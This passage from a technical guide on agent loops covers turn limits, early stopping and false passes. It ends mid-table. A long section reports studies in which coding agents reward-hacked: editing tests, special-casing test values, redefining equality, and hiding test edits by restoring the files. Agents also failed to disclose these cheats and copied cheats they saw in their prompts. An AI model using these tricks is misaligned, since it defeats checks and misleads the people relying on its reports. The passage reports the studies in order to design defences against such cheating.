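| 75th percentile | 63 | 71 | 54 | 65 | 54 | 57 |

The agent solved more tasks with the countdown in every case, and Claude and GPT-4.1 gained most under the tightest limit. But the estimate probably exaggerates the benefit, because it assumes that an agent stopped without warning leaves nothing usable, when it may already have edited the right files. SWE-agent submits whatever edits exist when it reaches its spending limit, and some of those would pass.

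A countdown also doesn't guarantee that the model will finish in time. Under the tightest limit, Gemini produced no patch on 63 of the 100 tasks, compared with 16 for Claude. Anyone adding a countdown should check how many runs end with nothing to submit.

The position of the reminder affects how much text the model must reprocess each turn. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) puts the maximum, completed and remaining turns in the system prompt and updates them before each action. The system prompt comes first, so changing a number there stops the cache from matching anything after it. Gao and Peng placed their reminder after the latest tool result, which leaves the earlier text unchanged and the cache usable.

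The loop can also reserve the last turn for an answer. *AdaTurn* (2026) trains agents to answer questions about images by gathering evidence over several turns. The agent receives its turn limit at the start, and on the final turn the system accepts only an answer. A builder can apply the same rule without training by turning off the tools for the last turn and asking for the best available result.

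### Stopping early on the basis of past runs

A turn limit treats a run that is one edit away from passing the same as a hopeless one. Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *EET*, tried to tell them apart with records of earlier work:

1. The system stores a short summary of each task that the agent has solved, including the problem, the main steps and the reasons for trusting the fix. The test used summaries from a separate set of 207 tasks.
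2. For a new task, the system looks for the stored problem with the most similar wording. If the match is close enough, that summary goes into the prompt.
3. After each code change or test run, the model rates its confidence that the current code solves the problem. The run ends if the rating is high enough.
4. Some agents write several patches and then choose one. For these, the model also rates each finished patch. A high rating ends the search because the patch is probably right, and a very low one ends it because more attempts would probably fail.

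Guo and colleagues tested this on 500 tasks with three agents, each tested with both GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. Cost fell by 32% on average, ranging from 19% to 55%, and the share of tasks solved never fell by more than 0.2 percentage points.

They also tried Gao and Peng's tighter extension rule, from the 25th percentile to the 50th. It cut costs by 41% but lowered the share of tasks solved by 10.7 points. This agrees with the original study, in which the same rule led to 5 to 11 fewer solved tasks out of 100 than having no limit.

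The published averages overstate EET's advantage, because they include an agent with a fixed workflow that can't use a turn limit. On the four combinations of agent and model where both methods apply, EET saved 26% and left the success rate almost unchanged. Guo and colleagues also didn't test the looser extension, from the 50th percentile to the 75th, which had lost fewer tasks in the original study.

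Early stopping reduced the cost, and past summaries kept the model from stopping too soon. When one agent kept early stopping but lost the summaries, its cost fell by 59%, but the share of tasks it solved also fell by 10.4 percentage points. With the summaries but no early stopping, it cost 3% more than the ordinary agent.

The confidence ratings were informative but far from perfect. Of the patches rated above 90 out of 100, 64% to 93% passed the hidden tests, depending on the agent and model, as did 9% to 14% of those rated below 40. A loop with a sound validator shouldn't use such ratings to accept a result, but could use them to help decide when to give up.

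### Checking whether the limit matters

A limit affects success only if runs reach it and would have passed with more turns. Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EpiBench*, varied the limit for agents that search scientific papers and read their figures and tables. Each task is a chain of questions, and the agent had 5, 10 or 15 steps for each question. (A step in EpiBench corresponds to a turn as defined here.)

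Going from 5 to 10 steps raised the share of chains that agents answered completely, and far fewer runs failed for lack of steps. Going from 10 to 15 made little difference, even though GPT-5.2 completed only 29% of the hard chains with 10 steps per question. Most of the remaining failures had other causes, such as finding the wrong paper, misreading a figure or combining evidence incorrectly.

A higher turn limit could have changed very little in Liu, Qian and colleagues' *AdaPlanBench* (2026). Models planned household tasks, such as removing wrinkles from a suit, under hidden restrictions, such as having no iron. The system revealed a restriction only when a plan broke it, and the model then revised the plan. GPT-5 needed 6.2 turns on average. Across the ten models tested, about 82% of runs ended with a plan that met every restriction. A stall rule ended nearly all the rest, about 18%,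 so few runs, if any, reached the turn limit.

The stall rule stopped a run after two consecutive turns in which the model broke no new restrictions, on the assumption that it was repeating known mistakes.

These results suggest checking how many runs reach the limit. If many do and more of them succeed with extra turns, the limit is too low. If many do but extra turns don't help, the loop needs better information or a different model, and a lower limit would save money. If almost none do, the limit protects against rare accidents, and its exact value matters little.

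A limit that suits one task may not suit another. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* allows 10 turns for database queries, 50 for command-line tasks and 70 for a simple navigation game.

### Limits in consumer chat

On 17 February 2023, ten days after launching its Bing chatbot, Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, counting a user's question and the reply as one turn. It did so after some users had published long conversations in which the chatbot became hostile or declared its love for them, and the limits had little to do with cost.

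Microsoft limited conversations with its chatbot to five turns, saying that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. Two days earlier, it had said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or reply in a tone Microsoft hadn't intended. After the fifth turn, users had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier conversation. Microsoft said that most people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had more than 50 messages.

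The session limit in effect forced a fresh start, which fits Laban and colleagues' later advice to start again with all the requirements in one message. But five turns left little room for stating requirements piece by piece. The teacher in the school-trip example would have reached the limit just after giving the last fact.

The stated reason doesn't explain the daily limit, because ten short sessions carry no more risk of confusion than one. Microsoft raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day within a week, and to 30 and 300 by June 2023. It was also changing the chatbot during this time, so the higher limits don't show that the original model could have handled longer sessions.

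Today's chatbots mostly limit how much a person can use them within a few hours or a week. These limits control cost and demand, but they don't stop a single conversation from going on too long, so users have to decide when to start a new one.

### Choosing a limit from ten pilot runs

Suppose a team builds a loop that repairs bugs in a shop's software and tests it on ten tasks with a generous limit of 60 turns. Nine runs pass, after 6, 8, 9, 11, 12, 14, 18, 24 and 38 turns. The tenth is still failing at turn 60.

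The average is 20 turns, but a limit of 20 would cut off two of the nine successes. The average is a poor limit when turn counts are skewed, as with the four-stage proof system described earlier. The 75th percentile is about 24 turns. The table compares several limits, again assuming 10,000 starting tokens and 500 more per turn.

| Limit | Tasks solved | Tokens read (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 turns | 7 | 1.77 |
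| 24 turns | 8 | 2.14 |
| 24 turns, extended to 40 if the run is progressing | 9 | 2.49 |
| 40 turns | 9 | 2.90 |
| 60 turns | 9 | 3.60 |

The failed run read 1.49 million tokens, or 41% of the pilot's total. Raising the limit from 24 to 40 turns solves one more task and uses 0.77 million more tokens. At the prices used earlier, those input tokens cost about $0.27 with caching and $2.30 without. A repaired bug is almost certainly worth more than either amount, so 40 is a better limit than 24. Raising the limit to 60 uses another 0.70 million tokens and solves no more tasks.

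The extended limit uses even fewer turns if the loop checks for progress first. At turn 24, it checks whether the run has produced a new best result in the last few turns, and continues up to turn 40 only if it has. The table assumes that the 38-turn run passes this check and the failing run doesn't. Gao and Peng's extensions had no such condition, so their results don't show how well the check would work.

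Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the 75th percentile, whose true value could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 60 turns, and the failed run might have passed at turn 65. The team should start with the limit of 40, record how many turns each run takes, and choose the limit again after about 100 runs. It should also let a few of the stopped runs continue, because if several of them pass, the limit is too low.

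The other limits can be looser, since they exist to catch accidents. A 40-turn run reads 0.79 million tokens, so a token limit of 1.5 million leaves room for some large files. If a turn takes 30 seconds, 40 turns take 20 minutes, so the team could allow 45 minutes in total and 5 minutes for any one command. A spending limit of a few dollars per run would be ample. The team also needs a daily limit across all runs, or a faulty scheduler could keep starting new runs that each stay within their own limits.

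The loop should prepare for its end before it runs out of turns. With about five turns left, it can tell the agent to stop exploring and get the best version into working order. On the last turn, the agent should only report. If the run still hasn't passed, the loop should return:

- the status "exhausted", with the limit that ended the run
- the best draft, which may not be the latest one, and the checks it passes and fails
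- the approaches that the agent tried and why they failed
- the turns, tokens, time and money used
- any question that a person needs to answer before another attempt

For the shop's software, the report might read: "The run exhausted its 40 turns. The version from turn 31 passes 11 of 12 tests. The refund test fails because the expected total leaves out tax. Should refunds include tax?" A person can answer that in a minute, and the next run can start from the version saved at turn 31.

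## Checking that a passed output is right

A run that passes within its turn limit can still end with a wrong output, because the loop keeps submitting drafts until the check accepts one. If the check sometimes accepts wrong outputs, each extra round gives a wrong output another chance to pass.

### How false passes build up

Suppose a task is beyond the model, and the check wrongly accepts 2% of its drafts. If the drafts are independent, the chance that at least one passes within $n$ rounds is

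$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^n$$

This is 2% after one round, 18% after ten and 55% after forty.

When a model can solve some tasks but not others, outputs that pass in later rounds are more likely to be wrong. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, the model has a 50% chance per round of solving each of 80 and can never solve the other 20. The check accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones.

| Round | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of the round's passes that are wrong (%) |
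|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 3 | 9.6 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 15 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 84 |

By the tenth round, almost every solvable task has left the loop, so most of what still passes is wrong. Over all ten rounds, about 5 of the 84 accepted outputs are wrong. The earlier formula for validators gave the same reliability in every round only because it assumed every draft was equally likely to be right. A loop should record the round in which each output passed, so that someone can check the late passes first.

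The 2% rate may also change during a run, because feedback shows the model what the check covers. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 30 whole systems, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of single features, while hidden tests combined the same features. Nearly all the visible tests passed in most settings, but many hidden ones failed. Further search steps did not reliably close the gap between the two pass rates, and the worst gaps often grew.

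In one run, an agent had to write a C compiler. An early version was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version contained no compiler, only a 2,900-line table of the correct outputs for the visible test programs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search kept it because its visible score was higher. Saving the highest-scoring draft is otherwise good practice, but it keeps the wrong draft when the score is misleading.

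Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving its purpose. But deliberate tricks like the table were rare, and most failures looked more like unfinished work. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its features didn't work together. Showing the agents some combined tests cut the database gap from 35 points to 9, but it widened the compiler gap by 25 points.

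### A judge that shares the writer's context

An early study found a similar gap in writing. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a model revise 23 college application essays five times each. (The first author is not the Pan behind the 2023 survey.) A second copy of the same model scored each version from 1 to 10 against a written rubric and suggested changes. Three people graded every version against the same rubric, without seeing the others.

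With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose and then levelled off, while the human scores stayed well below them and fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. A separate GPT-3.5 judge that saw one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones, so using a model as the judge doesn't by itself explain the inflated scores.

The researchers also varied how many earlier rounds the writer and the judge were given. When both had the same rounds, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, more with three shared rounds than with one. When one had three rounds and the other had one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Sharing the context therefore mattered more than its length. Pan and colleagues suggest that a writer and judge with the same history come to misinterpret the rubric in the same ways.

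GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and its human scores rose in the later rounds. Both models are now old, and the study never paired two different models. The study still supports using a judge that cannot see the loop's history to score the final draft.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

On ordinary tasks, it is hard to tell whether a program passed its tests legitimately. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) therefore changed tests so that they contradicted the written specification. For the shop-bill program, the specification might imply a total of £12.34 while one test expects £12.35. The agents were told to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so any pass showed that they had broken the rules, which the researchers call cheating.

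GPT-5 cheated on 76% of real software tasks with one altered test value, compared with 70% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 54% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 48% for Claude Sonnet 4. When two tests contradicted each other, the rates were 54% for GPT-5, 50% for Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of programming puzzles with one altered test value.

The agents cheated in four ways. Some edited the tests. Others added a special case to the code, such as a line that returns £12.35 for the bill used in a test. A few wrote programs that counted how many times a test had called them and changed their answers accordingly. Others redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded.

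Two studies from late 2026 used newer models. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) reused the programming puzzles from ImpossibleBench. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 simple Python tasks, each with one test that contradicted the specification.

| Study | Model | Impossible tasks on which it cheated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ghosh | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 21.7 |
| Ghosh | Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.8 |
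| Ghosh | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| Ozer and Nti | GPT-5.6 Sol | 86 |
| Ozer and Nti | Qwen3.7 Plus | 69 |
| Ozer and Nti | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65 |
| Ozer and Nti | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 |
| Ozer and Nti | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 |

Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 tasks in one study and never in the other, so these rates don't carry over between settings. They are also weak evidence of how often ordinary passes are false, because most test suites don't contradict their specification.

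In ImpossibleBench, letting models submit several times with feedback raised their average cheating rate on the contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%, and their average honest success rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%.

But the agent often cheated before it had failed repeatedly. Of the 55 cheats that Ghosh examined, 16 were in the first version of the program, before the agent had run any test, and the median cheat came at the fourth turn. A streak of failed tests predicted cheating no better than chance. The constant-rate calculation therefore suits accidental false passes better than those caused by cheating, and a low turn limit would prevent few of these cheats.

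### What instructions change

The wording of the task affected how often GPT-5 cheated, much more on small puzzles than on real software tasks. When Zhong and colleagues told the agent to stop and explain if a test looked wrong, its cheating rate on contradictory puzzles fell from 92% with looser wording to 1%. A similar change on real software tasks reduced the rate only from 66% to 54%.

Adding a single sentence to the prompt reduced cheating in newer models too. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 tasks with the ordinary prompt, 8 when Ghosh added that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, 6 when the prompt said "This session is recorded", and 1 when it told the model not to special-case tests. Its success on honest tasks hardly changed. Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying the specification takes priority over a conflicting test, and none of seven models cheated in 280 runs. Some of the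 earlier cheating may have come from unclear priorities, since the original prompt said the task would be accepted once all tests passed.

A loop's instructions often say that code passing the visible tests is accepted. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading this sentence, compared with 4 of 68 without it, although all of them had instructions not to cheat. A safer prompt states the code's purpose as the goal and describes the tests as partial evidence that the code achieves it.

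Instructions don't always help this much. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and judged that seven leading agents reward-hacked in 57.1% of runs. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered that rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

A false pass can also spread if it stays in the prompt. Vaid gave agents a record of a teammate's work, and 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat cheated as well. When the record presented the cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 still copied it. Labelling the cheat as rejected wasn't enough to stop this. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents who saw them in the record still cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 of its cases. If a later check exposes a false pass, it is safest to start over without it in the prompt.

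### Rules that the sample never showed

An output can match every example exactly and still be wrong about a case none of them covers. In *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, Aguilar Martín (2026) had language models write simulation code, and a system accepted the code if it reproduced a sample of recorded movements. A planning program then used the code to choose actions.

In one task, a cart moves along a line with a wall that random driving seldom reaches. If a recorded run touches the wall with probability $r$, the chance that $N$ independent runs all miss it is

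$$(1-r)^N$$

With a nearby wall and $r = 0.317$, ten runs all miss it only 2% of the time. With the farthest wall, $r$ is 0.0024, and even 100 runs all miss it 79% of the time. Getting that risk below 5% would take about 1,250 runs.

In the one-dimensional tasks, every sample without the rule led to code that passed the check but left the rule out. More rounds of refinement can't help, because the code already agrees with all the evidence. The planner drove the cart into the wall in every episode because the code predicted a large reward beyond it.

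When the rule was simple and the sample included examples of it, OpenAI's GPT-5 models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts, so the main limitation for simple rules was whether the sample contained such examples. When the rule covered a two-dimensional region, no model recovered it in 156 attempts, even with examples in the sample.

Testing the code again on the same sample adds no protection. A separate sample of $M$ runs lowers the chance of missing the rule to $(1-r)^{N+M}$, but random runs may still cover the wrong situations. Aguilar Martín calculated that only about 2% of the planner's queries fell in the region where the check was provably informative. The final tests are therefore better drawn from the situations in which people or programs will use the output, with added cases at known limits, such as an empty shopping basket or a refund larger than the bill.

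### Security flaws added by revision

Security depends heavily on such rare cases, and ordinary tests seldom cover what an attacker might do. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten secure pieces of C and Java code and asked GPT-4o to improve each one ten times, with no human review between rounds. The average number of flaws per piece was 2.1 after the first round and 6.2 in rounds eight to ten.

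Requests for new features led to 158 distinct flaws, requests for speed to 124, and vague requests to 67. Even requests to improve security led to 38. In one series of speed improvements, the first revision removed the checks that keep a program from writing outside its memory.

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, found the same pattern and tested ways to stop it. (This is not the Chen behind the self-debugging experiments.) After ten rounds, 43.7% of GPT-4o's programs had more flaws than at the start. The share was 28.6% when the prompts asked for better security. Three other models also added flaws, and the number of serious flaws rose in 10.5% of GPT-5 Nano's programs, 6.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 4.2% of DeepSeek-V3's.

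The researchers then placed different checks between GPT-5 Nano's revisions. One was a scanner that looks for known patterns of insecure code. Claude Opus 4.5 separately reviewed the programs for weaknesses that the scanner's rules don't cover. The table gives the percentage of programs that ended up worse on each measure.

| Check between rounds | More serious flaws found by the scanner | More hidden weaknesses found by the reviewer |
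|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| Tests | 10.4 | 22.9 |
| Scanner | 0.0 | 20.8 |
| Tests and scanner | 0.0 | 12.5 |
| Full system with protected code | 0.0 | 2.1 |

The scanner removed every increase it could detect, as expected from a loop that rejects such changes. It did not reduce the hidden weaknesses. Chen and colleagues argue that it made them worse by leading the model to attempt larger changes, but the percentages correspond to 20 and 12 programs out of 96, a difference that could be due to chance.

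The full system lists the parts of a program that security depends on and rejects revisions that remove them. In one example, a user asked for simpler code and the model deleted the function that checked users' input. The scanner did not flag the deletion, but the full system rejected it. A drawback is that the model completed only 77% of the requested revisions. The figures for hidden weaknesses also depend on one model's judgement.

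When a flaw passes the checks, agents can repeat it in later code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks in C and C++ projects, changing only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. The share of secure solutions was 35.4% lower on average when that code was insecure. The study included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the problem persists in recent models. Asking the same model for a separate review can find many of these flaws. Agents asked to review their own insecure code identified the flaw 69.9% of the time.

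Revision can also break ordinary functions, as it did in LoopsBench. In *CodeChat-Eval* (2026), functional correctness fell over a series of requested changes, with drops ranging from 19.2% for GPT-5 Nano to 69.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. A final check that covers only the latest request is therefore not enough.

### Proofs that assert nothing

Even a sound proof checker can accept a useless result if the statement to prove is trivially true. Suppose the shop-bill program comes with a proof that "true is true". The proof is valid, but it would be just as valid for a program that charged every customer nothing.

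Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem while building Forge, a refinement loop for software that controls robots. Claude Opus 4.8 writes a program in Java, and Forge translates it into formal models for three verifiers. Dafny checks the conditions that must hold before and after each transition, FDR4 searches for states in which the controller gets stuck or loops internally forever, and Isabelle proves general properties of the model. Forge turns each failure into a correction request for the next round.

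An early version of Wei and colleagues' templates produced Dafny files whose main validity condition was "true", and Isabelle files with "True" as the property to preserve. Both verifiers would have accepted these files for any program, so the first round would have looked like a success. Wei and colleagues rewrote the templates to state real properties and added an audit that rejects both of these trivial conditions. They counted a run as successful only if it passed all three verifiers and the audit.

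By this standard, all 15 runs, five on each of three robot controllers, succeeded within two or three rounds. None of 30 single attempts succeeded, so a few fresh starts probably would not have done as well. The verifiers' feedback was also necessary. When Claude received only compilation and translation errors, all 15 runs ended with a program that failed at least one verifier.

The audit found nothing in the recorded runs, because the new templates had already removed the problem. It also recognises only two patterns. A proof that every bill total is a number would pass the audit, but it would do almost nothing to show that the total is right. A broader test is to break the program on purpose, for example by removing the tax, and run the check again. If the check still passes, it doesn't cover tax. This also works for ordinary test suites, including those that report success because they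 contain no tests.

Forge is also limited because its proofs are about the extracted models, and Wei and colleagues haven't proved that a model always means the same as the Java program it came from.

### Defences and the evidence for them

Tests hidden from the model are the most direct defence against solutions that only fit the visible tests. In ImpossibleBench, hiding all the tests cut cheating to almost zero, but agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks because they had less information to work from. A reasonable compromise is to show the model most of the tests and hide a few that combine several requirements. The loop shouldn't return details of a failed hidden test to the model, because those details would gradually reveal the hidden tests.

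The final check should also run somewhere the agent can't reach. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) uses this design in 38 tasks. The agent can read one scoring program and, in some conditions, edit it. A second program in an isolated environment recalculates the score from data the agent can't see. Ghosh similarly copied each finished program out of the agent's environment and tested the copy.

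A separate model can do part of this check, but its reliability varies. Ghosh's judge, another copy of Sonnet 5.5, caught all 55 cheats and flagged 5 of 202 honest passes. Fixed rules caught 27 cheats. In ImpossibleBench, older Claude models caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on puzzles but 42% to 65% on larger software tasks. One judge accepted a violation because the agent had described it as "backward compatibility", meaning support for older versions.

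Protecting the test files is simple and leaves honest work almost unaffected. It helps most with models such as Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests, but it can't prevent a model from writing code that handles the test cases specially. Comparing the files before and after a run can miss edits. In three of Ghosh's runs, Sonnet 5.5 changed a test, ran it, and then restored the original, so only the log of its actions showed the edit. Rerunning the original tests on the final program makes such edits harmless.

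Agents also need an acceptable way to fail. Zhong and colleagues let agents flag a faulty task for a person and stop, which cut cheating on the contradictory software tasks from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. The option reduced cheating much less for Opus 4.1. A loop can record these stops under Macedo's "blocked" status.

Asking for a final report takes little effort. When Ghosh asked the Claude models what they had changed and what the user should know, they disclosed the special case in all 55 cheats. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned none of their 52 cheats. Other models may disclose less. The three models that cheated in Ozer and Nti's main experiment clearly disclosed the conflict in only 27% of runs, although they had identified it in their reasoning in 95%.

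There is less evidence for human review. Shukla and colleagues recommend it between rounds, but they tested only loops without it. None of these studies measured how many false passes a reviewer would catch in normal work. Reviewers can't read everything, so they should start with outputs that passed in late rounds, changes to tests, deleted safety checks and code that mentions a specific test value. Anyone who reads the change can easily spot a line that returns £12.35 for one particular bill.

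## Comparing models and loops under different turn limits

Even when every pass is genuine, a success rate depends on how many turns the agent had. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Qwen3 8B attempted each programming problem eight times, with up to ten turns per attempt, and solved 56.8% of the problems at least once. After reinforcement learning, the same model solved 66.5%. With a quarter of the turns, the original model solved 42.8% and the trained one 31.5%. Either comparison alone would mislead a reader who uses a different turn limit.

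Some turn limits hardly affect the results. When Liu and colleagues allowed 20 turns for household plans, only one of GPT-5's 307 runs reached the limit. In *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026), by contrast, a 24-turn limit ended 7 of 10 runs when the agent saw its full history, and 8 or 9 of 10 when the system compressed it. Task completion fell from 83% to 66% under tenfold compression, but more turns might have narrowed that gap. *Proof of Time* (2026) found that runs hit the limit mostly in the hardest settings, so a low limit probably prevents successes mainly on hard tasks.

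The same limit can also lower one model's score much more than another's. In *SynthDCB*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents that control simulated devices in homes, cars and phones. For five of the strongest models, they let the runs that had hit a 20-turn limit continue to as many as 50 turns. Each GPT model gained 0.13 percentage points, the DeepSeek model 3.1 and the Gemini model 14.7.

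### One long run or several short ones

An agent can spend 40 turns on one long run or on several short ones. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, introduced a measure that covers both choices. Pass@(K,T) is the chance that at least one of $K$ independent runs succeeds when each run may take up to $T$ turns. To estimate it, they make $n$ runs with the limit $T$, count the successes $c_T$, and calculate

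$$\text{Pass@}(K,T) = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c_T}{K}}{\binom{n}{K}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible selections of $K$ runs that contain no success. If 4 of 16 runs succeed, 66 of the 120 possible pairs contain no success, so Pass@(2,T) is 45%.

The table compares four runs of 10 turns with one run of 40 for three invented sets of tasks. All figures are percentages.

| Tasks | One run of 10 | Four runs of 10 | One run of 40 |
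|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has the same chance | 30 | 76 | 60 |
| Half have a 60% chance within 10 turns, half have none | 30 | 49 | 60 |
| Every task needs at least 15 turns | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Four short runs are better in the first set and worse in the other two. The first two sets have the same success rate for a single short run, so that rate alone isn't enough to tell which choice is better, and each task has to be run several times.

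The same total number of turns can also cost different amounts. If the context starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 500 per turn, the long run uses 790,000 input tokens and the four short runs use 490,000 in total. At the input prices used earlier, the long run costs $2.37 without caching and the short runs cost $1.47 in total. With caching, the costs are about $0.32 and $0.30.

Pass@(K,T) counts a task as solved if any run succeeds, even if nobody can tell which one did. It therefore suits tasks with a sound validator, which can identify the successful run. Without one, a judge has to pick the best run, and *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) describes evaluating whole runs as a fundamental challenge.

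Zhai and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 7B on questions that need two searches in order, such as the nationality of a film's director. The second search depends on the result of the first, so repeating a one-search run helps little. At 64 runs per question, a third search added less than two percentage points. After that, most gains came from extra runs.

The comparison between adding runs and adding turns favours adding runs, because it sets doubling the number of runs against giving each run one more turn. If each run has $T$ turns, doubling the runs adds $T$ times as many turns as the other option, or five times as many when $T = 5$.

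The number of runs can also change which model ranks higher. With one run, the original model answered 36.3% of these questions and a version trained by reinforcement learning answered 33.5%. With 64 runs, the trained version solved 81 of the 100 questions and the original solved 77. Six questions were solved by just one of the two models, five of them by the trained version, and that difference could easily be chance.

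With much larger budgets, *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that extending one session could at first improve results faster than starting independent sessions, but independent sessions gave larger gains as the token budget grew. One likely reason is that a single run has to correct an early misconception along the same path, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out.

Independent runs also reach a limit. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a 27B model a budget of 100 agents. Ten separate teams of ten beat 100 independent agents on 10 of 12 long tasks, and beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tested both.

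Zhai and colleagues prove that Pass@(K,T) cannot fall as the turn limit $T$ rises, because a run that succeeds within 10 turns would also succeed within 40. This holds only if the limit doesn't change how the model behaves. In *MT-PingEval* (2026), pairs of models had to identify an image by exchanging messages, with a fixed total number of tokens. The pairs did clearly worse when the same number of tokens was spread over more turns.

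### Where reinforcement learning helps

The four main tasks in the reinforcement learning study behind the opening example were playing a navigation game, writing programs, calling software tools and querying databases. The programming agent submitted a complete program on each turn and saw the test results before revising it.

The table shows how often at least one of eight runs succeeded for Qwen3 8B before and after training, in percent.

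| Task and full limit | Quarter of limit: original | Quarter: trained | Half: original | Half: trained | Full: original | Full: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 70 turns | 34.0 | 31.9 | 49.5 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 78.0 |
| Programming, 10 turns | 42.8 | 31.5 | 51.6 | 54.5 | 56.8 | 66.5 |
| Tool calls, 24 turns | 4.8 | 3.8 | 23.2 | 27.5 | 37.8 | 45.0 |
| Databases, 10 turns | 29.8 | 27.0 | 34.9 | 40.5 | 40.8 | 49.4 |

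The trained model scored higher than the other model on every task with the full turn limit, but lower on every task with a quarter of the turns. Some navigation and tool tasks become impossible with so few turns, but both models still scored well below the highest score possible under that limit. The programming and database tasks can in principle be solved in one turn, so impossible tasks can't explain the results there.

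To find out what training had changed, the researchers compared single steps by Qwen3 4B before and after training. They collected intermediate states from both versions' runs, had each version propose 16 next steps from every state, and averaged the quality of those steps. They measured quality as the share of unit tests passed for programs and as the exact value of each move for navigation.

The trained version chose better steps than the original in only 46.8% of the programming states and 42.8% of the navigation states. Ties may explain part of the shortfall from 50%, but the trained version's average step was also no better than the original's.

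The result reversed after an error. The researchers introduced errors by having a smaller model damage a program, or by making a random move that took the navigator further from its goal. From these states, the trained version chose better steps than the original in 67.3% of programming cases and 65.7% of navigation cases. It also finished more tasks, completing 38.5% in programming against the original's 22.9%, and 51.3% in navigation against 38.6%. In a separate test on 191 failed tool calls, it corrected 41.4% on the next step, compared with 27.2% for the original.

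Training had therefore made the model better at recovering from mistakes, which requires extra turns, without improving its ordinary steps. This fits the reward used in training, which was the same whether a run succeeded on the second turn or the ninth and so did little to encourage early success. During training on the programming task, the reward for whole runs rose by 0.331 while the average quality of a step fell by 0.097.

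Rewarding good individual steps can help, but requires a reliable way to judge them. Two training methods that give more credit to individual steps kept an advantage under tight turn limits in the navigation game, where moves are easy to evaluate. They didn't solve the problem in programming or database work.

### Training with varied limits

The researchers' remedy, BudgetMix, changes only the turn limit during training. For each task, it picks a limit at random from 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the full limit, rounded up to a whole turn. As in the tests, the prompt gives the limit, and a run that reaches it without succeeding gets no credit. On a ten-turn task, the model might have ten turns one time and two the next, so it has to learn both to make good early decisions and to recover from bad ones.

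BudgetMix improved on ordinary training by an average of 7.5 points with a quarter of the turns, 5.3 with half and 4.0 with three quarters. These averages cover two model sizes, three training methods and four tasks. With a quarter of the turns, Qwen3 8B solved 45.5% of the programming problems after BudgetMix training, compared with 31.5% after ordinary training and 42.8% before either.

Practice with short limits didn't noticeably harm performance on long runs. With the full limit, BudgetMix scored 1.3 points higher on average and lower in only two of 24 comparisons, by 0.3 points or less. Steps taken from ordinary states also improved.

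Part of the gain may come from familiarity with the prompts in the short tests, because an agent trained in the ordinary way never began a run with only three turns. BudgetMix is just as useful to someone who needs an agent to work under several limits, but it may have improved the model's general judgement less than the scores suggest. The models also had only 4 or 8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for leading models.

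### Search agents trained for too many turns

A higher turn limit during training can make an agent worse. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to answer questions by searching a local copy of Wikipedia. They used four training methods, each with limits of 4, 8, 16 and 32 search turns, and tested every agent under all four limits. One method, Search-R1, rewards only the final answer, while the other three also give credit for individual steps. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference.

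| Training method | Trained 4, tested 4 | Trained 4, tested 32 | Trained 32, tested 32 | Trained 32, tested 4 |
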